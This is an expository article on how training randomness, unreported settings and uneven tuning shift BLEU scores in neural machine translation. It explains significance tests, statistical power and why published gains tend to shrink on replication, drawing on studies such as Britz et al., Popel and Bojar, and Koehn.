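Papers usually list ensembling and reranking, which happen after training, but many influences on the score during training never appear in a paper. Some vary by chance, such as a network's initial weights and the order in which a processor adds numbers. Others are choices that researchers often don't report, such as which sentences to discard and when to stop training. In ordinary English–German experiments, retraining the same system typically changes BLEU by a few tenths of a point, while one unreported choice can change it by four points.

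### Training the same system again

In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) used more than 250,000 hours of processor time to study this question. They trained a recurrent network with attention on WMT's English–German data, changing one setting at a time and training each version four times from different initial weights. The baseline's score on newstest2013 averaged 21.78, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Almost all the other versions had standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.42.

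The two exceptions had eight-layer encoders with residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. They averaged 19.23 and 17.30, with standard deviations of 1.96 and 2.64, because only one run in four trained properly. The best run of the first version scored 21.97, slightly above the baseline's average. A team that trained this network once could have reported either a small improvement or a failure.

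Four runs give only a rough idea of the spread. When Britz and colleagues tested search settings on what should be the same baseline, its standard deviation was 0.25, five times the earlier figure. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 3.7 times an estimate from four runs. A true value of about 0.15 to 0.18 would fit both results. If a baseline and a new system each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain measured from one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.28, because it includes the variation from both.

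The spread in scores can be much wider when training data is scarce. *MGhana-ST* (Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on four Ghanaian language varieties together improves speech translation into English, using 1.6 to 6.2 hours of training audio for each variety. An earlier version of the analysis, with one run per system, found gains for three of the four varieties. The researchers then trained each system with three seeds.

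| | Trained alone | Trained together | Gain in single runs | Gain over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ga | 35.25 ± 1.63 | 35.76 ± 0.35 | +2.95 | +0.51 |
| Twi | 18.79 ± 2.20 | 18.85 ± 0.07 | +1.68 | +0.06 |
| Fante | 47.61 ± 0.79 | 42.50 ± 1.43 | +0.46 | −5.11 |
| Ewe | 15.48 ± 0.56 | 8.49 ± 1.15 | −4.46 | −6.99 |

The replication kept 17% of the original gain for Ga and 4% for Twi. Both gains are far smaller than the spread in scores among the systems trained alone, so Acquaye and colleagues treat them as no gain. Joint training had looked useful because it was compared with an unlucky run of the less stable system, the one trained alone.

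Chance explains the Fante result less well. Given the spreads in the table, a single-run comparison should vary by about 1.6 points, and the change from +0.46 to −5.11 is more than three times that. The spread estimated from three seeds may be too low, or something else may have changed between the two versions of the analysis.

At the other extreme, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–German Transformers on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs. They repeated some runs with four seeds and estimated a standard deviation of 0.003 in test loss, or about 0.3% in perplexity. The loss was therefore very stable across seeds, but models with equal loss can still differ in BLEU.

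### Why a fixed seed doesn't remove the luck

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though many researchers assume it does. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the order matter, so two runs with the same seed can still differ. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it equals 1 if the subtraction comes first.

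Such tiny differences grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 when only the order of the training data changed, and 0.22 when only the processor's arithmetic varied. When everything varied at once, it was only 0.26.

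Summers and Dinneen then changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training, the two had nearly the same accuracy, 90.12% and 90.0%. But repeating the experiment with different weights produced about as much spread as any other source of randomness. A small language model behaved the same way. They did not test translation, so their figures don't carry over directly.

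If changing one bit can move the score, giving the baseline and the new system the same seed doesn't cancel out luck, because any change to the network or its training disturbs the calculation far more. In *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, Martin Popel and Ondřej Bojar point out that changing a setting can also alter the random initialisation, even if the seed stays the same.

*Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024), a thesis on English and Irish, reports that models trained with the same seed and data differed by 1.2 BLEU points from English to Irish and 1.0 in the other direction. One set came from a notebook on Google's cloud service and the other from a script on a local machine with a different graphics card. The thesis attributes the differences to chance and hardware, but the programs also differed and there seems to have been one run of each,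 so the hardware's share is unknown.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that fixing one seed for replicability is risky, and that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting. That may be sensible for someone who needs one good model, but in a comparison of methods it is fair only if both systems get the same number of attempts. Otherwise, picking the best run can exaggerate a gain. In Britz and colleagues' experiments, doubling the encoder from two layers to four raised the average by 0.07 points, but the best of the four runs with the deeper encoder was 0.45 points above the baseline's average.

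### One setting at a time

Britz and colleagues averaged over four runs, so they could also measure how much ordinary design choices matter. The table shows some of these choices. Multiplicative attention compares two vectors by multiplying them, while additive attention passes them through a small network. GRU and LSTM are two kinds of gated memory.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on newstest2013 |
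|---|---|
| Additive attention instead of multiplicative | +0.69 |
| Four decoder layers instead of two | +0.59 |
| LSTM instead of GRU | +0.44 |
| Word vectors four times as large | +0.08 |
| Word vectors a quarter of the size | −0.28 |
| Multiplicative attention with vectors twice as large | −3.56 |

The advantage of additive attention depends on the size of the vectors it compares. Additive attention led by 0.69 points at the baseline size of 512, but the two kinds of attention tied at 22.33 when the size was 256. A paper that proposed additive attention and tested it only at 512 would have reported a gain that was repeatable at that size but could disappear if another team used 256.

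Search settings mattered more than any of the improvements to the network. Keeping one partial translation during search gave a score of 20.66, while keeping ten and fully correcting for length gave 21.80. The gains from the improvements also overlapped. Britz and colleagues combined their best settings in one model, which scored 22.19 on newstest2014, compared with 22.03 for the baseline with additive attention alone.

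One experiment by Britz and colleagues also serves as a replication. Reversing the source sentence had gained 1.3 points in the 2015 attention paper that built up its English–German system step by step. In Britz and colleagues' one-directional encoders, reversal gained 0.62 points with one layer and 0.78 with two, or 48% and 60% of the original gain. With four layers it lost 0.15 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The 2015 system's developers tested reversal before they added attention, which gives the decoder direct access to the start of the sentence and may leave less for reversal to improve.

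### Batch size, learning rate and when to stop

Popel and Bojar ran similar tests on English-to-Czech Transformer models. They plotted each model's score throughout training, which shows how much a result depends on when the score is measured.

The batch size is the amount of text the network processes before each update of its weights. On one graphics processor, the base model reached a BLEU score of 18 in seven hours with a batch of 3,000 word fragments, but took about three days with a batch of 1,500. The big model trained well with a batch of 1,450, but with 1,400 its score collapsed after two hours and recovered only slowly. Increasing the batch beyond 1,450 on one processor made almost no difference.

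The learning rate controls the size of each update. Any value from 0.05 to 0.25, in the software's units, gave almost the same result, but at 0.30 the score fell nearly to zero and stayed there. Raising the rate more gradually at the start, over 32,000 steps instead of 16,000, prevented this collapse at 0.30 and even at 0.50. Someone who copies a published learning rate but not the length of this warm-up could end up with a useless model.

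The number of processors also affects the result. Each processor handles its own batch, so eight of them process eight times as much text per update as one does. The table shows how long the big model took to reach a score of 25.6 and stay above it.

| Graphics processors | Hours to reach 25.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 600 |
| 2 | 203 |
| 6 | 56 |
| 8 | 40 |

In Popel and Bojar's experiments, training was more than three times as fast on two processors as on one. They stopped the single-processor run after 25 days, when it still had not clearly passed the target score. A small laboratory that reruns a published recipe on one machine may get a lower score even if it copies every listed setting.

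Stopping training too early can reverse a comparison. Popel and Bojar trained the same model on 16 million sentence pairs and on 58 million. With the smaller dataset, the score was slightly higher for the first eight hours but levelled off at about 25.5 after two days. With the larger one, it passed 26.5 after eight days and was still improving.

Many papers don't report how the researchers decided when to stop training. A common rule is to stop once the development score has not improved for a while. When Popel and Bojar tried it, both the training time and the final score varied widely between runs that differed only in their seeds. They also found that checkpoint averaging usually added about 0.2 points, but more than one point in some setups. Averaging also smoothed out fluctuations between checkpoints, so the score depended less on exactly when training stopped.

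Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, raised the Transformer's score by changing how it was trained. They used much larger batches and did part of the arithmetic at reduced precision to save time. Their model scored 29.3 on newstest2014 after 85 minutes on 128 processors, compared with the 28.4 that Vaswani and colleagues had published a year earlier. Adding a much larger set of web text raised the score to 29.8.

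The recipe's gain of 0.9 points is nearly as large as the 1.1-point gap between the original base and big models. It was measured against a copied score, so differences in scoring may account for part of it. After 2018, anyone who trained a new architecture with this recipe and compared it with 28.4 would have started with a lead of almost a point. The dynamic convolutions paper avoided this, since the 29.3 it copied appears to be the newer score.

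### Discarded sentences

Researchers often discard long training sentences to save memory. Marie and colleagues measured the effect by training Transformers on WMT's 2020 data with four length limits, counted in word fragments, and keeping everything else the same.

| Longest training sentence | English–German | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 80 | 29.8 | 20.0 |
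| 60 | 26.6 | 18.5 |

Lowering the limit from 120 to 60 reduced the score by 4.3 points in English–German and 1.9 in Japanese–English. Nearly all the English–German loss occurred after the limit dropped below 100, so lowering a limit can have little effect on the score until it starts to affect sentences like those in the test set.

Popel and Bojar's experiments suggest a reason for the English–German loss. Their models could not produce translations longer than the longest sentence they had trained on, even with a search setting that favours longer output. If BLEU's brevity penalty alone explained the loss, the system's output would have to be about 13% shorter than the reference. Marie and colleagues do not report output lengths, so missing training examples may also have contributed. Either way, Marie and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that OpenNMT's default limit of 50 tokens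 contributed to the poor scores its rivals reported for it.

The limit's effect also depends on batch size. With a batch of 1,500, Popel and Bojar saw BLEU drop after an hour of training whenever the limit was 70 or lower, and they couldn't explain why. With a batch of 2,000, a limit of 70 did no harm.

All the systems in the table used truecasing, which changes the first word of a sentence to the capitalisation it would have elsewhere. Without it, the score rose from 30.9 to 31.5 in English–German and from 20.4 to 21.1 in Japanese–English. Removing sentences that appeared to be in the wrong language lowered the English–German score by 0.6 but raised the Japanese–English score by 0.3. These comparisons seem to rest on one training run per system, and seeds alone could produce the smaller differences. The effect of truecasing is more believable because it was in the same direction in both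 language pairs.

### When tuning reverses a conclusion

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that neural systems did worse than older phrase-based ones when training data was scarce. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang disputed this in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), arguing that researchers had been using settings designed for large datasets. They used settings suited to small ones, including a smaller vocabulary of word fragments and heavier dropout, and their neural system beat a phrase-based one with far less data than the 2017 results suggested was necessary. The two teams used different language pairs, but the later result undermines the general claim that neural translation fails on small datasets.

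Ding, Renduchintala and Duh (2019), in *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations*, measured the effect of one of these settings, the number of merges used to build the vocabulary. The usual method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, so more merges give longer fragments and a larger vocabulary. Among papers from WMT's 2017 and 2018 research tracks, 30,000 to 40,000 merges was the most popular range, and none used fewer than 6,000.

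Ding and colleagues tried eight settings for the number of subword merges, from 0 to 32,000, on a small dataset in eight translation directions. For a six-layer Transformer, the best and worst scores differed by 2.4 to 4.0 points, and the best always came from 1,000 merges or fewer. A two-layer recurrent network was less sensitive, with differences of 0.8 to 1.8 points. A six-layer recurrent network varied by as much as 9.2 points, but its scores rose and fell erratically from one setting to the next, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of the vocabulary.

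The table, calculated from their scores, shows how the choice affects the Transformer's average lead over the two-layer recurrent network in the eight directions. "Tuned" means using the best-scoring number of merges for each direction.

| | Recurrent network at 32,000 merges | Recurrent network tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer at 32,000 merges | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Transformer tuned | +2.7 | +1.8 |

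When both systems use 32,000 merges, the recurrent network scores higher on average and in six of the eight directions. When both are tuned, the Transformer scores higher in all eight. Identical settings can therefore make the weaker system look better. The tuned results are slightly inflated because they are the highest of the published scores, and the Transformer also has more than twice as many parameters.

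*Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (2026), a study from last month, found a similar problem with the choice of baseline. It tests methods for training small Bangla language models to imitate larger ones. It includes two baselines with the same data and starting model, each trained with a reasonable recipe from a different codebase. One had a lower learning rate, smaller batches and more passes through the data.

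On translation, the two baselines differed by 0.032 in word overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between seeds, measured on another model, was 0.0063. One recipe left 47 of 1,000 outputs empty, which accounted for part of the difference, but without those outputs it was still 0.020. Switching from one baseline to the other changed most of the conclusions about ten other systems. Running more seeds would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same recipe. Bethard considers it risky to vary only the seed in this kind of comparison.

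### Tuning only the new system

In the same table of Transformer leads, tuning only the Transformer increases its lead from a fair 1.8 points to 2.7, while tuning only the recurrent network puts that network ahead by 1.4 points. Two honest teams with the same data could therefore publish opposite results, even if all their scores were correct.

Researchers can favor their own method without intending to. They spend months adjusting it and learn about its settings from every failed run, but they usually run the baseline once, with settings from an earlier paper. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage if those settings were chosen for a larger dataset or more processors.

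The obvious remedy is to give both systems the same number of trials over equally wide ranges of settings, and to choose the winners on development data. But each trial requires training a model, which takes a lot of computation. Xuan Zhang and Kevin Duh released a large collection of translation models already trained with different settings in *Reproducible and Efficient Benchmarks for Hyperparameter Optimization of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2020). Developers can use it to compare automatic search methods by looking up how each configuration scored instead of training it. Someone proposing a new architecture still has to train the trial models.

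Equal effort may not be enough for a fair comparison if the baseline is harder to train. He, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared two designs for translating speech directly into speech in *SimulS2ST-Omni*. Their design uses separate parts to plan the text and produce the sound, while the baseline does both in one decoder. They first trained the baseline with the same recipe as their own system, and it did poorly. They then developed a warm-up stage for it, which raised its total training time to about twice that of their design.

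The new design still led by 4.0 BLEU points from English into Chinese and 1.8 from Chinese into English, calculated on automatic transcripts of the speech. Those leads are more convincing than leads under the shared recipe would have been, because the developers had worked to reduce them. If a paper reports the number of trials and the training time for each system, readers can check whether the baseline received similar tuning and training.

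### Effects ranked by size

The table ranks the main effects roughly from largest to smallest. They come from different networks and datasets, so the order is only a guide. Entries for random seeds are standard deviations, and the others are differences between scores.

| What changed | Effect in BLEU | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate just above the workable range | Score fell nearly to zero | Big Transformer, English–Czech |
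| Longest training sentence, 60 fragments instead of 120 | −4.3 | Transformer, WMT 2020 English–German |
| Number of merges, best against worst | 2.4 to 4.0 | Six-layer Transformer, small dataset |
| Random seed, unstable network | 2.0 to 2.6 (standard deviation) | Eight-layer residual encoders, English–German |
| Random seed, very little data | 0.6 to 2.2 (standard deviation) | Ghanaian speech, each variety trained alone |
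| Ten partial translations and a length correction instead of one | +1.1 | Recurrent network, English–German |
| Different machine and program, same seed | 1.0 to 1.2 | English–Irish, both directions |
| Larger batches and a retuned recipe | +0.9 | Transformer, newstest2014 English–German |
| No truecasing | +0.6 | Transformer, WMT 2020 English–German |
| Checkpoint averaging | Usually +0.2, sometimes over 1 | Big Transformer, English–Czech |
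| Random seed, stable network | Up to 0.4 (standard deviation) | Recurrent networks, English–German |
| Learning rate within the workable range | Almost none | Big Transformer, English–Czech |

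## How large must a difference be before it can be trusted?

Part of a BLEU gain can come from luck, both in which sentences the test set contains and in which of the many networks possible under the same recipe a training run produces. The usual significance tests account only for the choice of sentences. On a test set the size of newstest2014, gains above about 0.6 points typically pass these tests. If retraining also typically shifts scores by 0.2 points, a gain has to exceed about 0.8 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Gains that pass either threshold still tend to shrink in replication, because researchers mostly publish results that turned out well.

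### The paired bootstrap

The most popular significance test in machine translation is the paired bootstrap. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, set it out because the textbook formula for the error of an average doesn't work for BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test set. The procedure is:

1. Translate the test set once with each system.
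2. Draw sentences from it at random until the new set is as large as the original. Any sentence can come up again, so some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Score both systems on the new set and note which one wins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, call it significantly better.

Suppose a test set has only five sentences and the score, unlike BLEU, is a simple average of sentence scores.

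| Sentence | Baseline | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 2 | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| 4 | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Average | 35 | 37 | +2 |

The new system wins by 0.8 if the first draw gives sentences 2, 5, 2, 4 and 1, but loses by 0.4 if the next gives 4, 2, 4, 2 and 3. Five sentences allow only 3,125 equally likely draws, so we can count them all. The new system wins 2,868 (91.8%), ties 45 and loses 212. Its two-point lead is not significant because it wins fewer than 95% of the draws.

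Comparing two systems on the same sentences makes the test much more sensitive, because a hard sentence usually lowers both systems' scores. In Koehn's experiments, a single system's BLEU score on 300 sentences was uncertain by two or three points in either direction. Yet paired comparisons on test sets of that size detected a true two-point difference between two systems in 65 of 100 cases.

Koehn compared systems that translated into English from different European languages. The full test set had 30,000 sentences of parliamentary proceedings, so Koehn knew the true differences between the systems. Koehn then cut it into smaller sets to see how often each would give a significant result.

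| True difference in BLEU | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is based on only ten test sets, so the 30% is three out of ten. The test's confidence levels were accurate or slightly too low. For example, 98% of the conclusions were right when the test gave a confidence of 95% to 97.9%. But all the pairs had true differences of at least half a point, so the experiment doesn't show how often a useless change would pass the test.

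The bootstrap also treats sentences as independent, which they aren't. When Koehn scored one system on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, its BLEU ranged from 21 to 37. With 300 sentences taken from all over the text, it ranged only from 27 to 31. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and a style, so a test set of whole news articles contains less information than one with the same number of unrelated sentences. Resampling it sentence by sentence probably understates the uncertainty.

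*On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) recommended the main alternative, approximate randomisation. The test swaps the two systems' translations of each sentence with a probability of one half, then recalculates the difference in scores. If the systems are equally good, swapping should have no effect on average. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. In the five-sentence example, 10 of the 32 possible shuffles give a difference of two points or more in either direction, so p is 0.31.

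Neither test is reliable with so few sentences, but on real test sets they agree. In *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) applied both to every pair of entries in WMT's 2012 Spanish–English and English–Spanish competitions. With BLEU and the usual 5% level, the two tests gave the same result for every pair. Riezler and Maxwell had considered a related bootstrap test too lenient, but Graham and colleagues pointed out that the published procedures compared a one-sided test with a two-sided one. SacreBLEU has offered both since version 2.0, and researchers can use either.

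### One sentence worth 6.8 points

A large difference in BLEU can fail a significance test while a small one passes. Marie and colleagues took a Japanese–English entry that scored 25.5 BLEU in WMT's 2020 competition and replaced its last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. The score fell 6.8 points to 18.7, but the paired bootstrap showed no significant difference between the two versions. Another entry that scored 24.8, only 0.7 points below the original, was significantly worse.

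The repeated token does so much damage because BLEU pools its counts. Some 10,000 extra words that match nothing reduce the precision of the entire test set. But the bootstrap often leaves the corrupted sentence out. When a program draws N sentences from a test set of N, the chance that it never picks a particular one is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 37%

In those draws, the two versions have identical translations and tie. The original therefore wins in only about 63% of all draws, far short of 95%. The rival's 0.7-point deficit presumably came from many sentences, so it showed up in nearly every draw.

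The test result is reasonable here, because the difference depends on one sentence and another test set might not contain a similar one. But the lack of significance doesn't mean that the two outputs are equally good, and a developer whose system repeats a word 10,000 times should still fix that fault.

Larger differences between ordinary systems pass significance tests far more often than smaller ones, so Marie and colleagues' conclusion that significance is independent of the size of the difference is too strong as a general rule. In a 2022 analysis of entries to the 2021 and 2022 competitions, cited in *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023), Benjamin Marie found that almost all pairs more than two BLEU points apart were significantly different (p < 0.001). Many researchers trust two-point differences without testing them. Lo and colleagues suggest that this habit may go back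 to a remark by Koehn that 300 sentences are enough to detect a difference of two or three points, though Koehn had warned that this finding was specific to those experiments.

### What the tests leave out

Both tests compare two particular trained models, whereas papers usually make claims about methods. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post, gives an example in which two models differed only in their random seed, yet one was better than the other under the paired bootstrap, with p = 0.03. That conclusion may be correct for those two models, but it isn't evidence about a method, because both were trained with the same one.

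Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured the same effect in pre-neural systems, whose final tuning step involved random choices. They compared two pairs of systems and repeated the tuning 50 times for one pair and 300 times for the other. The table shows p-values for comparisons that use a single run of each system.

| Runs compared | German–English, average gain 0.2 | Chinese–English, average gain 1.5 |
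|---|---|---|
| Lucky baseline, unlucky new system | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Median run of each | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Unlucky baseline, lucky new system | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

Depending on which runs it happened to get, a team could have reported a highly significant gain for either pair (last row) or found no significant gain (first row). Clark and colleagues recommended at least three runs of each system, and more for subtle effects, though even with five the p-value for the 0.2-point gain could range from 0.001 to 0.38. They suspected that researchers trust gains above one point partly because they sense that smaller ones don't reproduce consistently.

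To include both kinds of luck, we can add their variances:

standard error of the gain ≈ √(t² + (a² + b²) ÷ k)

Here t is the standard error due to the choice of test sentences, a and b are the standard deviations between training runs of the baseline and the new system, and k is the number of runs of each. For a test set of 3,000 sentences, t is about 0.31, an estimate explained below. If a and b are both 0.2, a plausible value for a stable network, a single run of each system gives a standard error of √(0.31² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.42 for the gain. To be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, a gain must be at least 1.96 times its standard error.

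| Experiment | Standard error | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each system, ignoring variation between runs | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| One run of each | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Three runs of each | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Three runs of each, on three test sets | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Extra runs on the same test set can't bring the standard error much below 0.31, so after about three runs it is better to add sentences to the test set. The formula slightly overestimates the standard error, because the variation between runs on one test set already includes some of the chance variation from the sentences.

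With the figures above, a team that ignores the variation between runs would accept about 7% of useless changes as significant improvements, instead of the intended 2.5%. If one change in five truly adds half a point and the others add nothing, about four in ten of the "significant" improvements would come from useless changes.

Hagmann and colleagues propose a more general test, which can include training settings as well as seeds. It models each sentence's score as

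score = β + c + s + error

where β is the baseline's average, c the new system's advantage (zero for the baseline's own scores) and s an adjustment for how hard the sentence is. The researcher fits the model once with c and once without it, using the scores from every run, and checks whether including c makes the data much more probable. The model needs a score for each sentence, so it suits BLEU badly, because single-sentence BLEU is so erratic.

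Hagmann and colleagues' main example is a training method for automatic summarisation, whose original paper reported the highest score from ten seeds. When they compared the best new system with the best baseline, the new one was significantly better, scoring 44.72 points to 44.15 on a measure of word overlap. When they included all 30 combinations of the settings and seeds they had tried, the new method's average fell to 41.06, and the baseline was significantly better.

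Seeds contributed little to this reversal. They accounted for 0.7% of the variance in the new method's scores, compared with 15% for a single setting that controls the method's strength. The method was meant to make training less sensitive to its settings, so this sensitivity counts against the paper's claim. That justifies averaging over bad values of the setting, even though a sensible user would pick a good one on development data.

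### How often a real gain is detected

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that a 2,000-sentence test set would detect a one-point BLEU gain about 75% of the time. They used four pairs of English–German systems, tested on WMT sets from 2016 to 2019. For each pair, they swapped the two systems' translations of one sentence at a time and recorded how much the difference in BLEU changed. Between 9% and 19% of the swaps left the difference unchanged. They then fitted a distribution to the results and simulated many test sets from it to estimate power.

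Their model also implies a formula for the standard error. If P₀ is the share of swaps that change nothing, b₀ measures the spread of the other effects and n is the number of sentences, then

t ≈ √((1 − P₀) × b₀² ÷ 2n)

P₀ averages 0.125 and b₀ averages 25.8 over the four pairs, which simplifies the formula to 17 ÷ √n. This gives the 0.31 used above for 3,000 sentences, and 0.38 for 2,000. The table uses this formula to extend the estimate to other gains and test-set sizes, still ignoring variation between training runs.

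| True gain | 2,000 sentences | 3,000 sentences | 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 36% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 75% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 2.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum acceptable power. They would need about 25,000 sentences, more than eight times the size of newstest2014, to detect a true gain of 0.3 points with that power. Riezler and Maxwell found that a drop of 0.3 points on 2,000 short sentences was not significant (p = 0.16).

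These figures may be too pessimistic for small changes to a network. The four pairs differed in architecture or training data, and their scores were 1.3 to 7.6 points apart. Two versions of the same system might agree on more sentences, which would make their difference easier to measure. On the other hand, Card and colleagues left out variation between training runs because papers reported too little about it. If each system's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold rises to allow for that, the chance of detecting a one-point gain with 3,000 sentences falls from 89% to 66%.

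Low power also makes failed replications hard to interpret. If an idea truly adds half a point, a replicator who trains each system once and tests on 3,000 sentences has only a 22% chance of a significant result. A nonsignificant result is therefore very weak evidence against a half-point gain. A replicator who reports the gain with its standard error gives readers much more information.

### Why honest gains shrink

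Suppose many teams test ideas that each truly add 0.3 points, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.3. To be significant, a gain has to exceed 1.96 × 0.3, or 0.59, which is almost twice the true value. About 17% of the teams get that lucky. If only they publish, the average published gain is

g + e × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = 1.96 − g/e

Here g is the true gain, e is the standard error, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. With z at 0.96, the average published gain is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.252 ÷ 0.169 = 0.75. A second group of teams that worked just as carefully and reported every result would find 0.3 on average, so 40% of the published gain would survive even though nobody made a mistake or broke a rule.

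The same calculation for other true gains, still with a standard error of 0.3, gives:

| True gain | Share of teams with a significant gain | Average published gain | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.80 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 1.05 | 95% |

Published gains average 0.70 points for useless ideas and 0.80 for ideas that truly improve the score by half a point, so the two are hard to tell apart. More precise experiments detect more of the real gains and exaggerate them less. In a text classification example from Card and colleagues, the true improvement is two percentage points. Statistically significant results would exaggerate it by a factor of 1.9 on average with a test set of 500 items, and by a factor of 1.1 with 2,000 items.

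Most recent translation papers don't run a significance test, but selection for large gains can happen without one. If authors and reviewers ignore gains below one point, ideas with a true gain of 0.3 points would appear in print with an average gain of 1.10, and 27% of that would survive replication. A higher threshold keeps out more useless ideas, but it further exaggerates the gains of the weak ideas that pass.

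Trying many variants within a single paper has a similar effect. Riezler and Maxwell warned that researchers who make many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They recommended stricter thresholds to correct for this. Readers can't make that correction themselves if the paper reports only the variant that worked.

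### The best of five runs

Researchers can also gain points by training the new system several times and reporting the best run. If scores follow a bell curve, the best run is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three runs, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten.

With a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, picking the best of five adds an average of 0.23 points to the new system's score. If the baseline was trained only once, the reported gain includes all of that 0.23. An idea that truly adds 0.3 points would then show an average gain of 0.53, even if every team published its result. A replicator who compares averages would recover 56% of that gain. For a less stable network, with a standard deviation of 0.4, picking the best of five adds 0.47 points, which is more than the idea's true gain.

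Choosing the best run by its score on development data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If development and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 across runs, the chosen run's test score is still, on average, 0.12 points above the method's mean score. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the mean of all five runs or, if both systems vary about equally, by choosing the best of five for the baseline too.

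### Years on the same test set

Koehn listed repeated use of one test set among the things researchers should not do. Researchers have repeatedly used newstest2014 for more than a decade. Suppose they try 100 useless changes on the same 3,000 sentences, and the choice of sentences alone gives each measured gain a standard error of 0.31 points. If the errors are independent, the best change will appear to gain about 0.78 points, but its expected gain on a new test set is zero. In practice, many of the changes would be similar, so the largest apparent gain would be somewhat smaller.

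The effect can also build up over time if researchers add the winning change to the next baseline and then look for further changes that help on the same sentences. Even if each team tested its final system only once, the field as a whole has been tuning on the test set. WMT's own competition avoids this because entrants translate new texts every year.

A replication on the original test set can still overstate the true gain, because retraining changes the luck of the training run but not the test sentences. If ideas truly add 0.3 points and are measured with the combined standard error of 0.42, the gains that pass the 0.82 threshold average 1.03 points, of which 0.73 is luck. A replication with new training runs and a new test set would yield 0.3 points on average, or 29% of the published gain. With the old test set, it could yield as much as 0.70 points, or 68%, because up to 0.40 points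 of luck from the choice of sentences could recur.

The true figure for the old test set is probably lower, because some of the luck from the choice of test sentences is specific to one trained model and does not carry over when the model is retrained. Even so, a replication meant to show whether an idea works on unseen text should include a test set released after the original paper.

### What to infer from a reported gain

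A reader can combine all this into a rough estimate. Suppose the authors trained each system once, tuned both equally well, and scored both the same way on 3,000 sentences. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the standard error of the gain is 0.42 points.

The estimate also depends on how good new ideas usually are. In the rebuild of 51 modified Transformers, more than half scored within 0.3 points of the baseline, and most were below it. The table therefore assumes that the true gains of all the ideas researchers try have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. The best estimate of the true gain is then

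reported gain × 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.42²) = 0.47 × reported gain

| Reported gain | 95% range from the measurement alone | Chance that a useless change does as well | Best estimate of the true gain | Best estimate if the new system is the best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 32% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 12% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | about one in a million | 0.9 | 0.9 |

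The estimates don't need to be lowered further to account for unpublished failures, because they apply to any measured gain of a given size, published or not.

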